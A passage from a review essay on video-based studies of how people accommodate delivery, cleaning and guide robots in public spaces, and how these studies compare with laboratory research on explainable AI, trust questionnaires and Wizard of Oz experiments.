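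Accommodating a robot is also different from accepting it. People may step aside only to get past, so a company would be wrong to take a robot's smooth passage along a pavement as a sign of public approval. The person with the buggy accommodated the robot fully but was visibly annoyed. Pelikan and colleagues mention San Francisco, where people protested and took direct action against robotaxis, as an extreme case of what can happen when developers forget the people who have to make room.

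This bears on whom designers mean by the "user". The customer sees little of the robot until it arrives, and the shop worker only loads it. Everyone it meets in between lacks the app and has to work out what it is doing from its movements. Robotics researchers call these people bystanders, passers-by or "incidentally copresent persons". Pelikan and colleagues reply that a window cleaner's activities are incidental only from the designer's point of view. They prefer "members of the street", to emphasise that each person is there as something in particular, such as a cleaner at work or a parent with a buggy, and that others can see this and act on it. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) uses a blunter term, "involuntary contributors". For that study, researchers walked along with robots in two districts and interviewed more than 30 people who regularly shared space with them, including delivery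 riders, sanitation workers and building managers. Such interviews can show how people who meet the robots every day have come to regard them, which the British videos could not.

### Why "collaboration" fits badly

Research on "human-robot collaboration" developed largely around industrial uses, and some researchers now borrow ideas from computer-supported cooperative work, a field that studies how people use technology to work together. A classic study in that field showed how controllers on the London Underground adjusted to one another's actions moment by moment. Reeves and colleagues ask whether anything comparable happens between a pedestrian and a robot.

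The most telling case took place at the entrance to a shopping centre. One pedestrian walked quickly across a robot's path and the robot braked hard. A second pedestrian had already stopped to let the robot through. Seeing it stationary, this person hesitated and then started walking, as people do when a driver waves them across. The robot moved off again, turning towards the pedestrian, who hurried clear. The second pedestrian had taken the stop as an offer to go first, but it seems to have been a reaction to the first pedestrian. The robot gave no signal to confirm that the second pedestrian could cross, or to apologise for moving off.

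Reeves and his co-authors conclude that what looks like collaboration here is mostly one-sided, with people making sense of the robots and working around them. They consider dropping the word "collaboration", but doubt that researchers would give it up without a replacement. They also consider marking it with an asterisk, but think that would look obscure. They prefer to describe what people do, which is often accommodation and sometimes regulation, Reeves and Porcheron's term for how families contained their Echo.

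The argument resembles Reeves's earlier objection to "conversation", but it relies more on evidence of how current robots behave, so better robots could weaken it. If a robot slowed early, kept to one side and held still once it had given way, much of the asymmetry in these recordings would disappear. The choice of case also limits the conclusion, because a pedestrian and a delivery robot have no shared task and were never likely to be collaborators. Three days of fieldwork on the pavement can't settle whether a factory worker and a robot arm assembling the same part should be called collaborators.

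### Cleaning robots in an airport

In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) found similar trouble in six hours of video they recorded of two models of cleaning robot in a large European airport. This is not a fully independent check, because Pelikan worked on both projects and the approach is the same, but the robots, the building and the other researchers were different.

In one clip, a robot stopped in the middle of a hall, in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child. All four stopped too. After a few seconds they began to walk around it, but the robot started again and moved into the mother's path. She pulled the child along almost at a run to get past. When a machine stops, people can't tell whether it is giving way or stuck. Brown and colleagues call this the "halting problem", a term from earlier work on self-driving cars. The pedestrian at the shopping centre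 had the same problem.

Another robot drove toward the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stayed where it was, turned its steering wheel from side to side, and eventually went around the queue, which made the third person move too. Anyone could see that these people were waiting to be served and that only a counter was beyond them, but the robot could evidently do no more than avoid hitting them.

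The airport study also shows some of the staff the street studies missed. When passengers came off a plane and surrounded a robot at the gate, the cleaning supervisor had to drive it away by hand. The researchers chose clips that showed the robots' difficulties, and they note that the robots moved without problems much of the time. The clips are therefore good evidence of the problems that can occur, but not of how common they are.

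### Following a guide in a museum

Museum visitors who choose a robot-guided tour still have to make room for the robot. For *On Being Guided*, Reyes-Cruz, Reeves and colleagues (2026) put a commercially available robot called Temi in a public gallery for a week. It led visitors to six places in about 15 minutes, playing videos and speech about the exhibits. The researchers filmed ten tours, each with one or two participants, for a total of more than two and a half hours.

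To move on, a visitor had to tap "Next Stop" on the robot's screen, which meant standing where the robot was about to go. Every visitor the researchers observed then made space in some way. In the smoothest starts, the visitor stepped aside, waited to see which way the robot was heading and followed it. One visitor set off while the robot was still turning and had to stop and start again when it came across their path. Such false starts were more common early in the tour. Later, some visitors walked several metres away after tapping the screen, or went straight round to the back of the robot, which suggests that they had learned to distrust their guesses about its direction.

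Following the robot also made visitors answerable for it. When it drove up close behind someone photographing an exhibit, one of the two visitors on the tour pointed to it as the photographer turned round. Others smiled at strangers, explained what was going on or apologised for the robot. Visitors wouldn't need to do this for a human guide, who can say "excuse me". A robot on the street usually has nobody with it who could apologise.

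The robot's arrival at an exhibit could also be awkward. At the first exhibit, a couple stopped behind the robot, where they couldn't see its screen, and waited until they realised that this was the stop and shuffled sideways to see. On another tour, two people were standing where the robot was meant to go. It moved back and forth until the visitor pointed this out and they stepped aside, and the robot then directed its presentation at the wall.

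Reyes-Cruz and colleagues accept that some of what they saw may come from the limits of this robot. A better one could turn its screen to the audience, for example. They expect that people will also need to answer for other machines in front of others. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one week in one gallery, with volunteers who knew they were on camera.

### The Stockholm study

The street research has continued in Stockholm, where Starship runs Sweden's first fleet of delivery robots to operate without a person walking alongside. The Swedish innovation agency Vinnova's *When delivery robots enter public spaces* (2025) describes a project that runs from May 2025 to May 2027 with 1.38 million kronor from the agency. Researchers film encounters and interview people on the street to inform Swedish policy and international standards. Over two years, they should be able to see the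 same pavements in snow and darkness, and perhaps watch people get used to the robots, which was not possible in three days in England.

*Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, 2026), which Reeves co-authored, is a white paper on the first quarter of the project. It covers the design and early lessons but doesn't yet analyse any encounters. The partners include Starship, the City of Stockholm and the Swedish Transport Agency, which grants the permit Starship depends on. The authors acknowledge that this creates "power dynamics" within the project. The partners watch street videos together and have followed a robot through the city as a group.

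Some of the problems they identified are legal. Swedish rules put the robots in an existing class of motor vehicles, so the city couldn't use that class to ban them from narrow streets without also banning motorbikes. It is also unclear who is liable when a badly placed shop sign or building materials cause a collision. Other problems resemble those in Milton Keynes, such as seasonal Christmas tree sales, which affected the robots' routes.

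The Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute (VTI, 2026), a partner in the project, reported first impressions of the public's response in March. It said that the study covered 15 robots, five of them in the City of Stockholm, and that the city had received barely any complaints. Many people seemed to find the robots cute, and the only reported problem was slight congestion outside a warehouse where the robots park. This is encouraging for Starship, but complaints are a poor measure of how much people accommodate the robots, because someone who has to stop with a buggy for a few seconds is unlikely to write to the council.

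## How this differs from laboratory and questionnaire research on trust and explanation

Researchers who want a better measure than complaints usually count what people do or give them questionnaires. In August 2023, a team filmed pedestrians in an underground passage in Ulm, Germany, while two robots took turns cleaning it. From about two hours of video, the team coded whether each of 498 people looked at the robot or changed course, how sharply they turned, and how close they were at the time. About 91% looked and 55% changed course, most of them by less than 45 degrees and from more than 1.2 metres away. 64% of people changed course for the larger robot and 48% for the smaller one.

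Figures like these could help an operator choose a robot that gets in fewer people's way, and the street recordings from England can't supply them. But the figures have limits too. The larger robot also took up more of the passage, and because the team didn't film the passage without robots, nobody knows how many people would have changed course anyway.

A second person coded 12% of the material as a check. Agreement on changes of course was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Better training would probably raise that number, but an ethnomethodologist would still ask how coders recognise a swerve as a response to the robot. They do so with the same everyday ability that pedestrians use to understand each other's movements, and the finished table doesn't describe that ability.

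### Rating explanations of a self-driving car

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making AI systems' outputs understandable, usually by generating and testing explanations. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied the explanations people themselves give and which ones others like.

They first showed 54 people in the United States short animated clips of traffic, seen from above. There were 14 clips, and each person saw seven. In one, a blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and a child then emerges from behind a truck. Participants described what the blue car did and answered three more questions about it:

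- Why did it take these actions over others to reach its goal? (This asks for a "teleological" explanation, one that cites a purpose.)
- How did the situation influence it? (This asks for a "mechanistic" explanation.)
- What changes to the scene would have made it act differently? (This asks for a "counterfactual" explanation.)

A separate group of 382 people then rated 986 of the answers, excluding the plain descriptions. Each person watched one clip and rated 13 explanations of it on five-point scales, which covered how satisfying, complete and detailed the explanation was, among other qualities. Answers to the first two questions scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones. The best predictor of a high rating was how much raters thought the explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever question the writer had been answering. For a clip in which the car stops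 at a crossing, "It just followed the directions" averaged 2.06, and an answer about obeying traffic laws and keeping pedestrians safe averaged 4.8.

Gyevnar and colleagues told half the writers that the car drove itself, and this made no detectable difference to the ratings. They conclude that people readily talk about such cars as having goals and beliefs. The comparison is less informative about the raters, because the questions they answered about quality always referred to a self-driving car.

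This is careful work, and its authors share some of Reeves's impatience with their field. They complain that XAI researchers too often judge an explanation only by how accurately it reflects the algorithm (its fidelity), without asking whether anyone would give or want such an explanation.

### Explaining as something two people do

In *What "counts" as explanation in social interaction?*, Albert, Buschmeier and 11 colleagues (2023), including Reeves, Pelikan and Porcheron, argue that explaining involves at least two parties at a particular point in time, and that both have to keep contributing. An explanation that suits one person at one moment may be useless to someone else, or to the same person a minute later. On this view, no context-free measure, including fidelity scores and ratings, can settle whether an explanation works. Horizon, a research institute at Nottingham, says in its announcement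 *What counts as explanation in social interaction?* that the aim is to prompt "critical reflections" on XAI's technical idea of explanation, not to establish a general metric.

The argument draws on work from within XAI. In *Explanation as a social practice* (2020), Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues had already criticised the field for concentrating on the content of explanations and neglecting the person who receives them. Katharina Rohlfing called this treating explanation as "a one-way street" in an interview for Bielefeld University's *developing explanations together* (2025). Albert and his co-authors gave their paper at a conference run by TRR 318, the German research centre she belongs to. The programme for the centre's *Measuring Understanding* also lists a keynote by one of them, Sylvaine Tuncer, on using video to study understanding.

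Conversation analysis adds detail about what the receiver contributes to an explanation. emcawiki's *CHI2022-Explainability-in-action*, a call for papers for a proposed workshop at the main HCI conference, gives the example of someone who hasn't caught a remark. The speaker usually repeats all of it if the listener says "huh?", but may repeat only the name of the place if the listener says "where?" The listener shows what needs explaining, and the speaker fits the explanation to that. The call also points out that people usually explain themselves when called to account, and that any explanation could go further. The people involved decide when they have heard enough for what they are doing.

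In the car experiment, the researchers made that decision by choosing the 14 scenes and asking for an explanation of each. They asked raters how much an explanation would help them, but left the answers out of their analysis. Their data were written sentences, detached from whoever wrote them, and an explanation counted as successful if strangers scored it highly. An EMCA analyst would want a recording of a passenger in such a car when it brakes. The passenger might ask what happened, or see the ball and ask nothing. If someone or something gave an explanation, the analyst would count it as successful if what the passenger said and did next showed that they could carry on.

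When people in the experiment were asked only to describe what the car did, many wrote that it waited for pedestrians to cross, or something similar. Gyevnar and colleagues found wording about purposes in 38% of the descriptions. Ordinary descriptions like these often make conduct understandable without a separate explanation, which is close to what ethnomethodologists mean by calling actions accountable.

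The claim that no context-free measure is adequate is harder to accept in full. The preference for purposes was fairly consistent across all 14 scenes, so averages can capture something stable. But the scenes varied only the traffic. The rater was always at a screen with nothing at stake, and a different kind of system might change the result. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an experiment by Celar and Byrne on an app-like algorithm that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, where people found counterfactual explanations *more* satisfying than mechanistic ones. Designers can use such averages as a starting point, but not as proof that an explanation will work for a particular person.

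Letting participants decide what needs explaining also has a drawback. Someone who is refused a loan may not know there is anything to ask about, and may politely accept a poor explanation. People's requests in the moment are good evidence of what they need to carry on, but they may be owed a fuller explanation.

Part of the complaint about one-way explanation is now out of date, since a user can tell a chatbot "I don't follow" and get a different answer. Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI explain AI?*, found that whether people treated this as explaining something together depended partly on the layout of the interface, the delay before replies and what users already assumed about the AI's role. Users also worked out their own ways of deciding what counted as evidence, which could differ from what the designers intended.

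### Two meanings of trust

Trust researchers often use the same design as the car experiment, with a questionnaire at the end. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports an experiment in which programmers each used three versions of an AI review tool, which gave full explanations, reduced explanations, or little or no explanation. They rated their trust in each version on a seven-item scale, and full explanations scored highest on every item. The effect was statistically clear (F(2,66) = 8.25, p = 0.0006), and the version of the tool accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores after setting aside stable differences between people. The degrees of freedom (2 and 66) imply only 34 participants.

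Other experiments had similar results. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people made decisions about loan applications with help from an AI system. Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones, and was lower with fixed explanations than with interactive ones. This questionnaire result gives some support to the idea that explanation should be a two-way exchange. The gain was smaller in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), where rule-based explanations raised the average total on a trust questionnaire from 56.4 to 59.9, with a standard deviation of 8 to 10 points. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, warns that explanations may increase trust in some contexts but that this is "not a given across all situations".

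These scores measure attitudes, and the questionnaires measure different ones. The loan study's items covered confidence, predictability, reliability, accuracy and efficiency, while Gyevnar and colleagues asked whether an explanation helped people judge when to trust the car. Helping people make that judgment is a better goal than raising trust, because people shouldn't trust a system more when it is wrong.

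Garfinkel used "trust" differently in a 1963 paper, to mean relying on others to keep to the expectations that make a shared activity possible. He had students play noughts and crosses with unsuspecting people. The student would rub out the other player's mark, move it to another square and then take a turn as though nothing had happened. Many of the other players were bewildered or annoyed, and tried to work out what game they were now playing. They had been relying on the rules without having any particular attitude towards them, and this reliance became visible when the student broke the rules.

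When the pedestrian at the shopping centre took a robot's stop as an offer to go first and started across its path, they trusted it in roughly Garfinkel's sense. The same person might have reported deep suspicion of delivery robots on a questionnaire a minute earlier and still stepped out. Similarly, someone who rates their trust in an assistant at five out of five might check everything it produces. Laboratory researchers can study reliance as well as attitudes, for example by logging how often people follow a system's advice, as the loan experiment's software could do.

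Reeves does not seem to have criticised trust questionnaires directly in print, but he does warn against treating EMCA as one more method alongside them, because the two are used to answer different questions. A recording can show trust in Garfinkel's sense, which here means what people counted on a robot to do, whereas a questionnaire can measure how favourably they feel towards it.

### How an experiment gets made

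Reeves has also used the approach to study laboratory research itself, including his own group's. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020) analysed video of a 2019 experiment to find out how people would naturally give spoken orders to a robot vacuum cleaner. Twenty-one people took part, one at a time, in a food chemistry laboratory. One researcher stood with the participant and introduced five cleaning tasks. The robot couldn't understand speech, so another researcher, the "Wizard", sat in the same room posing as an observer, steered the robot from a tablet and typed its replies on a laptop.

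The researchers had written a protocol and an outline script of which requests should work, but the script did not include "move" as a valid command. When a participant used it, the Wizard had to decide on the spot whether the robot would understand. The Wizard accepted the command, and from then on "move" worked for everyone. The researchers recorded such decisions on sticky notes and copied them into a document afterwards, so that they would treat later participants the same way.

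Some decisions went less well. One participant stopped the robot and told it, "I'm going to direct you to a new area to clean." The script called for the reply "where should I clean?" whenever someone asked for cleaning without naming a place. But the participant might have been about to guide the robot by hand signals, which it wasn't supposed to understand. The Wizard had about a second to choose and made the robot say it didn't understand. Porcheron and colleagues accept that this could count as an error.

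Later in the same session the robot stalled. The researcher beside the participant said, "I think it's having a problem now." The Wizard typed "I have a problem", and the robot spoke the words aloud. To the participant this presumably sounded like a machine reporting a fault, but it was also one researcher answering another without revealing that a person was controlling the robot. The first researcher adjusted the speaker on top of the robot, then announced that he or she would tell it to clean, which let the Wizard know to start it again.

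The instructions later became a public dataset. In *RoboClean elicitation study data of spoken natural language instructions*, Fuentes, Porcheron and Fischer (2023) provide transcripts, timestamps, categories and the robot's replies, which they describe as the result of matching a protocol. They also link to the paper on the Wizard, which anyone using the data should read, since a table can show that "move" succeeded but not that this was because an earlier participant had happened to say it.

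Wizard of Oz experiments still have value, and Porcheron and colleagues, who call them "cooperatively accomplished trials", recommend rehearsals, a shared protocol and a running record of decisions. They argue that following a protocol takes judgement, as following the photocopier's instructions did for Suchman's users. Online surveys involve judgement too. Gyevnar and colleagues removed 100 of the 1,447 sentences they collected, including answers such as "Nothing I can think of". That is sensible if the aim is to compare explanations, but some of the deleted answers may have been accurate reports that a scene offered nothing to change.

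### What a few recordings can support

Five households and three days on English pavements are tiny samples by the standards of survey research. The traditional ethnomethodological answer, which goes back to Sacks, is that everyday competences are general because strangers have to be able to use them with one another. A single well-recorded case, such as the pedestrian who matched a robot's pace, can therefore show a practice that a great many people share.

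An unusual case can strengthen a rule. Pelikan, in *Reconfiguring HRI*, recalls Schegloff's study of 500 telephone calls, in which the person who answered spoke first in all but one. An experimenter might have dropped that call as an outlier, but Schegloff found that the caller had spoken first only because nobody said anything after picking up. The caller was in effect ringing again, which showed that callers expect the other person to begin. It took 500 calls to find this exception, so a large collection is useful to conversation analysts too.

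Pelikan also describes an exception, a man called Ulrich who was introducing himself to Cozmo, a small toy robot, at a dinner party. The robot was slow to learn his face, so he gave up and asked it whether it liked the local beer. It then performed the happy dance its designers had meant for a newly learned face. "Oh yes," said Ulrich on its behalf, and everyone laughed. Someone running an experiment could have excluded him for not following the procedure. Pelikan kept him in because people at home do get distracted, and because his case shows that a robot's carefully designed signal can take on another meaning when it arrives late.

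I find the appeal to general competence convincing for the human half of these encounters.

It covers the robot's side of the interaction less well, because a software update can change how every robot in a fleet behaves overnight. It also doesn't show that a norm about who goes first on a pavement in Northampton holds in Stockholm.

Generality is also different from frequency. A recording can show that people sometimes mistake a robot's stop for an offer, but not how often they do so or whether a flashing light would make the mistake less common. The best reply is that researchers have to know what the mistake looks like before they can count it, and the poor agreement between the coders in Ulm suggests that accurate counts depend heavily on this. The two kinds of work can be combined, as when Greiffenhagen and colleagues first worked out what hotel guests were doing at the kiosk and then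 counted how many did it. Estimating the effect of the light would still require a comparison with robots that lacked one.

Critics can also object that video gives no access to what people privately believe. Pelikan answers that EMCA is less interested in private intentions than in what is publicly available to everyone present. This is reasonable for studying coordination, because the other people on the pavement don't have access to private intentions either. But the recording misses anyone who dislikes the robots so much that they take another street, whereas an interview or a survey could find them.

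Faults that nobody notices are a more serious problem. Suppose a lending system marks down applicants from one district and gives each of them a fluent, plausible reason. The applicants ask a question or two and understand the answers. A recording of the meeting might show nothing wrong. Analysts can sometimes go beyond the recording, as Reeves and Porcheron did when they checked the Echo's logs, but finding this bias would mean comparing many decisions. Satisfaction ratings could miss it too. In the study by Gyevnar and colleagues, the people who wrote explanations had only watched animations, and their readers rewarded answers that sounded right. Finding this kind of fault requires the technical audits that Albert and his co-authors consider too narrow.

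Designers complain, more practically, that they can't easily use a close description of one dinner party to improve a robot. Pelikan concedes that generalising from such examples to other robots and settings is still difficult. She proposes making video analysis part of the design process, so that a team records people with a prototype, changes the prototype and records again. She also helped set up a course that teaches designers to do this. The proposal is sensible, but she doesn't yet have results showing that it produces better robots.

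A company that wanted its delivery robots to announce "I am waiting for you to pass" would need several of these approaches. Video from the street could show whether people took the announcement as an offer, who they thought it was for when two were approaching, and whether they had already walked on before it finished. The company could run a trial with and without the announcement to estimate how many fewer people hesitated, and survey residents to find out whether they were tired of hearing it. It would have to check the robot's software to learn whether the robot really was waiting for anyone.
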